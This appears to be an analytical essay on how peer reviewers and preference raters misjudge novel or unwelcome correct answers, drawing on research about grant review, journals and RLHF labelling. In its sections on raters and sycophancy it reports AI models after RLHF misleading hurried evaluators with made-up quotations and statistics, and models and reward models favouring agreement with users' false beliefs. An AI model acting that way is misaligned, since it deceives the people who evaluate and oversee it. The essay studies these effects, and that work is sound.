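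Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest did (standard error 0.33), after adjusting for each proposal's average quality and each evaluator's generosity. This estimate is considerably uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.5 points, but it is half the typical spread in scores that remained after these adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues could treat distance as the cause because the proposals were randomly assigned. They suggest that it takes expertise to see why an idea might fail, but not to see why it would be valuable if it worked. Rivalry could also explain the lower scores, but scores did not drop suddenly for the very closest work, as they might if evaluators were protecting their own research areas.

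Up to a point, more novel proposals scored higher. The most novel fifth scored lower, and they account for most of the overall decline. A straight line through all the data drops by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64) from the least to the most novel proposal. Four years earlier, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) had analysed the same competition and reported a uniform penalty, with each standard deviation of novelty lowering a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points. In the later paper, moderately novel work has an advantage.

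The experiment does not prove that novelty lowered anyone's score. It assigned evaluators to proposals at random, but applicants chose how novel to make their proposals, and the most novel ideas may also have been vaguer or less likely to work. Boudreau and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences statistically, using information including the applicant's publication record and the proposal's length, references and topics. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or some 50 proposals at about 14 evaluators each. That is a small number for estimating a novelty penalty while adjusting for so many other differences.

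The estimate also depends heavily on these adjustments. Without them it is −0.25 (standard error 0.20), which is compatible with no penalty. Boudreau and colleagues find it reassuring that the penalty grows with the adjustments, because it means that the differences they could measure had been masking it. A sceptic could answer that an estimate that grows tenfold after adjusting for some differences might change again after adjusting for others. The researchers concede that very novel proposals may simply have worse prospects on average.

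They found no sign that close experts treated novel proposals more harshly, or more kindly, than distant evaluators did. But the estimated interaction between distance and novelty was −0.38 with a standard error of 1.06, so an interaction of a point or more in either direction could have gone undetected. The result therefore doesn't show that expertise makes no difference to how people receive novel ideas.

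If unfamiliarity only made judgement harder, scores for distant or novel proposals should vary more around the same average. Boudreau and colleagues found different averages and no detectable change in variation, although *Choose Your Moments*, a study of biomedical funding, reports that novel ideas less often receive consistently high ratings. Either an error shared by reviewers or lower true quality would produce a lower average with the usual variation.

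### Novelty is not the same as risk

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied a larger set of ordinary grant decisions, but without randomization. They examined 103,164 funding periods of grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. At the end of each period, scientists can apply to renew the grant. They measured risk in four ways: whether a project's results tended towards great success or failure, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from familiar topics, and whether the project differed from what others in the field were doing. On every measure, the renewal rate was lower for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth, by 4.0 to 11.1 percentage points.

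However, more novel grants were renewed more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that a project can be new without being risky, such as when a scientist applies a reliable technique to a subject nobody has tried it on. A risky project can also be based on an old idea that keeps failing.

They considered whether the penalty for risk might be deserved, since public agencies have to show steady results. To test this, they looked at the few risky projects that won renewal, which should turn out better than the safe ones if reviewers hold risky work to a higher standard. Patents did cite the later papers from these projects more often, which suggests that the standard was too high, though patents reflect practical use, which is only one aim of a medical grant. The penalty was also steeper in novel areas of research.

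All such data leave out the work that nobody proposed. In a survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists supported by a fast-moving private programme said they would change their research significantly if grant agencies did not constrain them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI research, models how avoiding exploratory work could become self-sustaining. When reviewers judge by superficial signs of quality, authors gain by writing papers designed for acceptance, which take less effort than exploratory ones. As such papers multiply, reviewers' workload grows and careful review becomes harder to sustain. In the model, a temporary reward for careful reviewing can reverse the cycle if it lasts long enough, and exploration then keeps spreading after the reward ends. These results come from assumptions about effort and reward, not observations of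 AI conferences, but they show how even a modest preference among reviewers could greatly affect what people write.

### Journals that prefer novel papers

The best evidence against a general penalty for novelty comes from *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which used review records for some 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals, two in biology (*Cell* and *Cell Reports*) and 47 in the physical sciences. Most earlier studies looked only at published papers, so they could not show whether journals were rejecting novel ones.

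Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty through the journals a paper cites. For every pair of journals in the reference list, they compared how often other papers cited both with how often this would happen if citations were shuffled at random. A paper counts as novel if some of its pairs are very unusual, and as conventional if its typical pair is common. A standard cell biology study that adds one technique from a distant field can be both.

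The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustment for features such as the number of authors and references. This is a substantial difference given that they accepted 32% of papers overall. Conventionality mattered far more, with the most conventional fifth accepted 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. Papers that combined an unusual element with a familiar foundation generally did best, much like the moderately novel proposals in the medical school's competition. *Cell* was an exception, because its editors sent fewer of the most conventional papers out for review.

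These data are missing many rejected papers. The researchers generally needed a published version to calculate novelty, so they left out rejected manuscripts that never appeared elsewhere. About half the papers rejected by *Cell* are missing for reasons like this, as are most of the physics submissions. If journals everywhere turned down the strangest papers, the data would exclude them, and the true advantage of novelty would be smaller than 5.9 points or absent. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked a subset of *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscripts and found that novelty still predicted acceptance. This check addresses the concern that papers had changed during revision, but it doesn't correct for leaving out papers that were never published.

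### What happened to the papers later

Another approach is to see which papers scientists later come to value. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the rest, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. The accepted papers attracted more citations on average, so the editors generally chose well. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them before outside review.

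The rejection of all of the top 14 papers is less damning than it sounds, because the journals accepted only 62 papers, under 8% of those eventually published. If they had chosen the 62 at random, they would still have rejected all of the top 14 about one time in three. The record therefore shows a failure to recognize outstanding work, but no special hostility to it. It also doesn't establish that the 14 papers were unconventional, since a paper can become famous for a useful dataset or a large trial. EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016) reports the study's more cautious suggestion that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work.

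Citations are an imperfect measure for comparing rejected and accepted papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that a rejected paper may improve through reviewers' comments before it appears elsewhere, so its citations can overstate the quality of the version that was rejected. It also notes that publication in a prominent journal attracts citations by itself, which inflates the counts for accepted papers.

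Novel papers also take longer to become highly cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked 14 years of citations to research articles published in 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher if the journals came from distant fields. Only 11% of papers were novel by this measure. The top 1% in each field, which they called highly novel, had 40% higher odds than ordinary papers of being among the most cited 1%, but were also more likely to be among the least cited 10%. During the first few years, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited.

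Highly novel papers had 62% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations in other fields, but no significant advantage in their own field even after 14 years. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of resistance from established ways of thinking, though a paper that borrows from a distant field might simply be more useful there. If resistance is part of the reason, specialists could be slower than outsiders to appreciate an unusual contribution to their subject, and a preference rater has only minutes to judge one.

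Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited, was about 18% lower than for comparable papers. Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with the advantage for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared papers submitted to the same journal, whereas Wang and colleagues saw only where papers were published, and researchers may submit highly novel work to lower-impact journals from the start. Wang's highly novel papers were also far more extreme than Teplitskiy's most novel fifth, which could have done better on average even if a few papers in it were too novel for reviewers.

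### Why the results differ

Grant reviewers judge ideas, while journal reviewers judge finished results. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) shows that this difference alone could turn a preference for surprising work into a penalty, even if no reviewer is biased. The paper assumes that scientists value a study by how much it changes beliefs. Suppose an experiment would settle whether there is life on Mars, and 70% of experts are practically certain that there isn't, while the other 30% are equally certain that there is. The result is worth 1 to each expert it proves wrong and 0 to each expert it proves right.

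Suppose someone does the experiment and finds life. The result surprises 70% of the experts, so its average value is 0.7, and a journal should be keen to publish it. Now suppose that the same person first has to ask for funding. If each reviewer asks only "what would I learn?", every one of them answers "nothing", because each expects to be proved right. The proposal is worth 0. If reviewers consider what their colleagues would learn, the sceptical 70% expect a finding of no life, which would surprise 30% of the field, and the other 30% expect the opposite. The average value is then

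0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

This is still well below the 0.7 that the finished discovery would receive. The researcher who believes in life on Mars can't convince the reviewers in advance, because only the result could convince them.

The model fits much of the evidence. Proposals lost marks for extreme novelty, while finished papers gained from it. Renewal panels, which favoured novel grants, could see results from the previous funding period. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* describes a study of European grants in which the bias against applicants with a record of risky research arose mainly at the first stage, when panel members saw only a CV and a brief description. Concern about feasibility could explain the same pattern, since a finished study has already proved feasible. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports the view that grant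 reviewers focus too much on feasibility and possible pitfalls. But the 2012 analysis of the medical school's competition attributed less than half of the novelty penalty to doubts about feasibility.

But Mahoney's reviewers also saw results, as did those who read about the unorthodox obesity treatment, and they still penalized the papers. Gross and Bergstrom assume that everyone accepts what the experiment shows, whereas Mahoney's reviewers questioned the experiment itself. A finished result therefore helps unfamiliar work only if the judge finds the evidence convincing. An AI answer that gives a surprising conclusion with no support is like a grant proposal, while one with a proof the rater can follow is closer to a finished paper. If the rater can't follow the proof, its correctness may not improve the rating at all.

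The journals' preference for novelty also came mostly from editors. Editors at the 49 journals sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Among papers with equally favourable reviews, they later accepted the most novel 7.0 points more often, and at *Cell* 18.1 points more often. When Teplitskiy and colleagues pooled the journals, the outside reviewers showed no strong preference, though those in physics somewhat favoured novel papers. The researchers counted a request for major revisions as a favourable review, so they could have missed a mild dislike of novel papers. Editors compete for readers and want to publish papers people will talk about. Preference labels usually go to the reward model without passing through an editor, so the reviewers' near-neutrality is more relevant here than the 5.9-point advantage.

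Even that neutrality applies to only one kind of novelty. Measures based on keywords or cited journals detect unusual combinations of subjects, but not conclusions that readers don't want to hear. Mahoney's welcome and unwelcome papers had the same bibliography, so Teplitskiy's method would have given them identical novelty scores, although reviewers treated them very differently. The large studies and the small experiments can therefore both be right, since reviewers may not mind unusual combinations of ideas but still resist papers that contradict their views.

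A correct AI answer is therefore more likely to be marked down for its conclusion than for combining sources or methods in an unusual way. The evidence about conclusions is old and comes from a few small samples, while the evidence about unusual combinations is recent and covers tens of thousands of papers. Readers rejected vos Savant's answer to the three-door problem because of its conclusion. The answer used only elementary probability, so any count of unusual combinations would have classed it as conventional.

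## What does lack of time do to a judgement?

A sceptical judge can come to accept a surprising answer by working through the evidence, but that takes time. Peer reviewers usually spend a few hours on a paper, while preference raters may spend less than a minute comparing two answers.

### Hours for a paper, minutes for a comparison

*A billion-dollar donation*, which estimates the cost of peer review, cites three surveys of reviewers. Two found averages of 6 and 8.5 hours per review, and the third found a median of 5 hours. All three relied on reviewers' own reports, and people tend to overestimate how long they work. *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* found a median of 3 hours across about 400 reviews for three journals in 2022 and 2023.

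Software can time preference raters directly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items from each of two datasets, taking a median of 47 to 48 seconds per item. That figure excludes pauses longer than 30 seconds, though raters may have spent some of them thinking. Harder comparisons take longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) logged about seven minutes (419 seconds) for a choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question.

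Even raters who take several minutes may have little time to think. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters took a median of 5.2 minutes to read two 450-word stories and rate them on six qualities. Reading the stories at 250 words a minute takes 3.6 minutes, which leaves 1.6 minutes for the ratings. The fastest rater's median was 108 seconds, so that person either read at 500 words a minute or skimmed. *ResponseRank* (2025) also raises the possibility that raters skim long texts. By comparison, a reviewer who spends three hours on a 7,500-word paper can read it at 250 words a minute in half an hour, which leaves two and a half hours to check it and write the report.

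### Does more time improve a review?

In a 1998 study of reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*), Nick Black and colleagues found that reviews improved with time spent up to three hours, but not beyond. *Being critical and constructive*, a reviewing guide for librarians, cites another study in which reviews that took at least four hours tended to be better. But these reviewers chose how long to spend, and a conscientious person may both work longer and write better reports.

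Experiments could separate the two explanations, but there are very few. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found 22 randomized trials in biomedicine. Only three comparisons concerned speeding up peer review, and they were too different to combine. In economics, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran an experiment with 1,500 referees for the *Journal of Public Economics*. Referees given four weeks returned their reports sooner than those given six, and the quality of the reports hardly changed.

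A deadline limits the days until a report is due, not the hours a referee spends on it. A referee given four weeks may still spend only three hours reading. Studies of the pandemic have the same limitation. Serge Horbach found in 2020 that 14 medical journals had roughly halved their turnaround time for coronavirus papers, but we can't tell from that how long anyone spent reading them. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to spend more or fewer hours on the same paper.

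### Missed errors and false alarms

In 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied named about two weaknesses on average. Richard Smith, the journal's editor at the time, later described what was probably the same test, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Reviewing journal articles*. He said the paper was 600 words long and a fifth of the reviewers found no errors. A paper that short takes a few minutes to read, so lack of time can't be the only reason reviewers miss errors.

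In a similar test in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent 203 reviewers a paper about an invented drug trial, with many major and minor errors. Only 15 recommended acceptance and 117 recommended rejection, but about two thirds of all the reviewers missed that the results did not support the conclusions. Reviewers can therefore reject a bad paper without noticing its worst fault.

Both experiments measured missed errors. With an unconventional correct answer, the risk is the opposite mistake, a false alarm, in which the judge sees a fault that isn't there. Testing reviewers on a paper full of real faults can't show how often they would reject a sound one, because a reviewer who rejected every paper would have given the right verdict in Baxt's test.

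In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Those who spent longer were more accurate overall and missed fewer errors, but they also "corrected" more suggestions that were already right. They chose their own pace, so suspicion may explain both the extra time and the unneeded corrections. If the extra time caused those corrections, giving raters more time would lead them to catch more wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

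### Why haste should hurt unusual answers most

Suppose that 90% of familiar-looking answers are right, but only 10% of strange-looking ones are. A thorough check gives the correct verdict 95% of the time. If a strange answer passes, the probability that it is right is

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.68

so the rater should accept it. A hasty check gives the correct verdict only 60% of the time. If a strange answer passes that check, the probability is

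0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.14

and the rater should still reject it. By the same arithmetic, a familiar answer that fails the hasty check is still 86% likely to be right. The hasty check can't change either verdict, so a sensible rater may as well skip it and go by appearance.

With these invented numbers, when the rater judges answers by appearance instead of checking them thoroughly, overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 90%. But the share of correct strange answers that the rater accepts falls from 95% to zero. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss this second drop.

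### Padded reviews

Judges also use length as a sign of quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested this at NeurIPS 2022 in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023). They made a longer version of each of ten paper reviews without adding anything useful, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version.

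The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Coverage gained the most of any criterion, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. When Goldberg and colleagues compared ratings of the two versions of a review, the padded one scored higher about 64% of the time, with ties counted as half. If preference labels split 64 to 36, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the padded answer 0.58 higher. But each evaluator saw only one version, and a rater who sees both answers may notice the padding.

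The trial varied length, not time, so it doesn't show that haste makes people favour long texts. Length is also a useful cue when writers aren't padding their texts. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer referee reports tended to receive more citations, and *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* suggests word count as a simple measure of review quality. But judging answers by length puts a short, correct one at a disadvantage, such as a bare table of the three cases in the Monty Hall problem.

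Goldberg and colleagues also found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance. This comparison was not randomized, but it controlled for the reviews' length and quality. Like Mahoney's psychologists, the authors seem to have thought less of work when they disliked its conclusion.

### Raters against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a strict time limit for judging AI answers. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage, while an AI model argued for one of them. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words, or 15 minutes of reading. The evaluators used the full three minutes and chose wrongly 41 to 43% of the time; guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In the other task, ten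 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. They were wrong 31% of the time.

Wen and colleagues then trained the models with RLHF and had people evaluate the new answers. The models had barely improved at the tasks, but the evaluators approved far more of their wrong answers than before.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
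| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programs, the overall error rate rose by 14.4 points and approvals by 14.3, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. Almost all the additional mistakes must therefore have been approvals of incorrect programs rather than rejections of correct ones.

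According to the evaluators' comments, quotations and statistics convinced them in the passage task, even when the model had made these up. In the programming task, they looked for familiar kinds of bug and ran a few simple tests. After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on the tests, and many wrong programs passed. An oddly written but correct program would pass the same tests, so a quick check that raters can run should partly protect correct answers written in an unfamiliar form.

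Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults in the passage task. The reward models never saw the passages. The model in training saw only shortened ones, about 87% of which lacked the information needed to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

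The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The faulty training did not affect the error rates from before RLHF, which show how badly people judged answers when they had no time to read the passage. But nobody judged the same answers without a time limit, so we can't tell how many mistakes came from haste.

### Five minutes per exam question

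Hasty review can also leave mistakes in an answer key. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of AI models. They estimated that reviewing each question would take three to five minutes. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, later checked the chemistry and biology questions against published studies. It judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues then ran their own check and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert counts as disagreement. Across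 the whole exam, they put disagreement at 15.4%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, confirming 668 as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 unsettled. Many revisions corrected the wording or the explanation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers. But on questions where the original problem or answer contained an error, AI models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the revisions. Some of that gain probably came from clearer questions, and some from correcting false alarms, where the old key had marked correct answers wrong.

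The way Phan and colleagues chose questions made careful review more important. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it, and a model will appear to fail whenever the answer key is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models can solve 80% of the rest. All of the questions with wrong keys get through, along with a fifth of the others, which make up 19% of submissions. Wrong keys then account for 5 out of every 24 accepted questions, or 21%. Nobody has compared five-minute reviews with longer ones, but reviewers clearly had many errors to catch in a short time.

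### What relieves the pressure

Giving raters more time may not help much unless it makes their checks far more reliable. In the earlier example, where only 10% of strange answers are right, a strange answer that passes a check is more likely right than wrong only if the check is correct more than 90% of the time. Improving the check from 60% to 80% would not change any verdicts. Some raters lack the knowledge to reach 90%, however long they have. Unlimited time was not enough for the summary checkers in Saunders's experiment either.

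Developers can at least avoid rewarding haste. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on human labelling, reports that strict limits on viewing time lower performance. It recommends fair hourly pay based on how long the work actually takes, instead of a flat rate per item.

A rater can check an answer more reliably in the same time if it comes in small steps. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant who picks door 1 loses by switching if the car is behind door 1 and wins by switching if it is behind door 2 or door 3. A rater can check each case in a few seconds without knowing probability theory. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a similar idea by having a model divide flawed programs into simpler parts. Non-experts then solved a third more problems and worked about three times as fast. The experiment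 measured how well people repaired faulty programs, so it doesn't show whether they would also accept unusual but correct programs more often.

Asking raters to point to particular passages adds little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took 455 seconds per pair to mark the parts they liked and disliked, 9% longer than they took just to choose the better answer. A reward model could learn from these marks that a rater disliked one sentence in an otherwise good answer.

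An AI critic can direct a rater to the step most likely to be wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones. Wen and colleagues point out that few tests of such aids have used subtle, misleading errors.

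Imaginary bugs are the greater danger for an unconventional correct answer. A critique that faults "switch" because most people expect one half would reinforce the rater's mistake. A more useful critique would lead the rater to reread the question and check whether the host could ever open the door hiding the car. To find out whether critiques help raters judge such answers, researchers would have to show raters correct but odd-looking answers, with and without critiques, and count how many they reject.

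## Which correct answers should raters underreward?

Peer reviewers mark down conclusions they disagree with, and preference raters have little time to get past that first reaction. Findings like these predict that raters will score five kinds of correct answer too low, and that unfamiliarity will lower scores only slightly in three situations. Preference data test some predictions well, some partly and some not at all. The confidence given for each prediction is a rough judgement of how likely a careful experiment is to confirm it.

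### Conclusions that contradict a common belief

A rater who is sure of a wrong answer sees the right answer's conclusion as a mistake, even without finding a fault in its reasoning. Mahoney's psychologists treated unwelcome results this way, and so did most of the people who wrote to vos Savant.

The closest test comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users who are wrong. The paper compiled 266 misconceptions, including the false belief that a probability density can never exceed one. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, its density there is 2, because width times height must equal 1.

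For each misconception, an AI model wrote two replies to a user who believed it. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued for the misconception as persuasively as possible. Five crowd-workers compared each pair without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those the AI model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

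This supports the prediction only weakly. Most crowd-workers presumably reject some of these misconceptions, such as that climate change is a hoax, so the correction is the conventional answer. The crowd-workers judged which reply was better and weren't asked what they believed. The misleading replies also had an unfair advantage, because each was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

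Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had fitted to a mix of human and AI judgements. When the correction was a single sentence with no argument, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the misleading paragraph higher 95% of the time. Corrections with reasons usually scored higher than the misleading paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The bare corrections were also much shorter, so length may explain part of the difference.

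The effect was smaller in ordinary preference data. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, but no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

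But agreeing with a user is often correct, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) had an AI grader assess whether the user's claim was valid before it assessed the replies. Across three datasets of human comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable reply only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

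Their counts also show what happened when only one of two replies made a mistake, either by agreeing with a mistaken user or by firmly objecting to a correct one.

| Dataset | Who compared the replies | How often the reply that wrongly agreed won | How often the reply that wrongly objected won |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 55% | 26% |
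| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 50% | 39% |

Raters rejected wrong objections but tolerated wrong agreement, or slightly favoured it. If they had cared only about accuracy, they would have rejected both. The AI grading also introduces error, since three different graders agreed only moderately about which replies were at fault (kappa 0.39 to 0.52). Grading errors pull the percentages towards 50%, so the true preference for wrong agreement could be somewhat stronger.

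Even so, the penalty is far smaller than in the Monty Hall experiment, where only 13% of people chose correctly, probably because many raters did not share the user's mistaken belief. People who do share it may behave differently. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people who had talked with a sycophantic AI model rated its replies as higher quality and were more willing to use it again. No preference dataset records what the raters believed, so the exact prediction that raters who hold a false belief will mark down its correction remains untested. Confidence in that prediction is still about 90%.

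AI judges can make a similar mistake by assuming that the question's premise is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI models grade university-level proofs, describes problems that asked for a proof of a false statement. When a strong model pointed out the error and gave a valid counterexample, AI judges deducted marks because it had not proved the statement. On a false statement in algebra, they gave marks to invented proofs that human graders scored zero. A correct answer that rejects the question's premise may therefore score lower with an AI judge than with a mathematician.

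### Strange answers that take long to check

Hurried raters go by appearance, so a correct answer that looks odd should lose more often when the rater doesn't have time to check it.

Raters do seem to avoid the work of checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, annotators showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. In a comparison, choosing either answer takes the same work, so the easiest way to save effort is not to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found signs of this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked one group of crowd-workers to mark specific errors in AI answers and another group to rate the same answers overall. Refusals to answer, which are easy to see, lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors, which take work to find, lowered it much less. Crowd-workers also agreed least about factual errors, with a chance-corrected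 agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

Time pressure is likely to lead raters to make similar mistakes, because everyone on a project works to the same deadline and pay rate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that working conditions can push raters' mistakes in the same direction, and that the usual checks for agreement will not catch these mistakes.

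Nobody has given raters different amounts of time to judge correct answers that look strange. The mechanism is plausible, but peer review research has no direct evidence for it either, so confidence in this prediction is about 75%, lower than for unwelcome conclusions.

### Ideas borrowed from another field

Evidence from peer review suggests that raters may not distrust arguments from fields they don't know, such as an argument about the Monty Hall problem based on the behaviour of pigeons. In the medical school's grant competition, evaluators far from a proposal's subject gave it higher scores than those close to it. Highly novel papers also did best when measured by citations from other fields. If raters resemble these evaluators, they may miss the weaknesses of an argument from an unfamiliar field and score it generously.

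Comparisons could still work against such an answer. Grant evaluators scored each proposal separately, whereas a rater who doesn't follow the pigeon argument can confidently choose a rival that uses familiar mathematics. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and nobody has tested this with preference raters, so a penalty is only about 50% likely.

### Unusual routes to the expected result

Raters will probably penalize an unusual method less than an unusual conclusion, because a rater who knows the result can at least check the conclusion. The four statisticians who disliked vos Savant's reasoning still accepted her advice. In the study of 49 journals, outside reviewers were close to neutral about unusual combinations of sources. But some penalty seems likely, because a rater who expects certain steps may mistake their absence for a gap in the argument.

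No study of human raters isolates the effect of a solution's method on its rating. There is weak evidence that AI judges penalize unconventional methods. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares AI judges of research-level mathematics with a check based on a solution's consequences. The AI judges were more likely than this check to score correct AI solutions above average, and less likely to score correct human solutions above average. Human and AI solutions differ in layout, length and level of detail as well as method, so any of these could explain the result. Strictness alone doesn't explain it, since two of the judges gave above-average scores to more than half of the wrong solutions.

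I am about 65% confident that raters penalise an unusual method, and around 85% confident that they penalise it less than an unwelcome conclusion.

### Unfamiliar and hedged wording

The best measurement in preference data concerns wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for typicality bias, a preference for familiar kinds of text when quality is equal. Several findings in psychology suggest that people have this preference. For example, text that is easy to process tends to seem more truthful.

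The researchers needed a number for how typical an answer is. They used a base model, which has learned only to continue text and so gives a high probability to wording of a common kind. They then assumed that the reward an answer gets from raters has three parts:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer) + noise

The parameter α measures how much familiar wording adds to an answer's reward. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

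*Verbalized Sampling* estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers replied to the same question and had the same correctness rating, then calculated each answer's average log probability per token (a word or part of one). It fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to see whether this average predicted which answer people had found more helpful.

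More typical answers did win more often. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Being one standard deviation more typical than its rival multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, so it would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. With a difference of that size, the base model assigns the more typical answer's tokens about 1.8 times as much probability as its rival's, on average.

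This is an advantage of 0.35 to 0.39 points on the reward model's scale. The padded reviews at NeurIPS gained about 0.58 by the same formula, and the wrong Monty Hall answer would gain 1.9. These figures come from different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that unfamiliar wording lowers a correct answer's score much less than an unwelcome conclusion does.

The estimate could be too low or too high, because the correctness ratings may not hold quality constant. Raters may already have marked a strange answer down for correctness, in which case matching on those ratings hides part of the bias. But of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may be clearer or more complete, and a rater would be right to call it more helpful. The formula also had no term for length, so part of the apparent preference for typical text could be a preference for longer answers.

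A second check by the same team is less informative because it did not match the answers for quality and AI had supplied some of the labels. The team took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 52% to 62%. The lowest figures, 52% to 56%, came from human comparisons of summaries.

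Typicality covers only part of what makes wording unfamiliar or unconvincing. To test the effect of confidence, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make AI models answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Cautious answers got the worst ratings of any style. Some of those low ratings were deserved, because 24% of the cautious answers were refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary answers.

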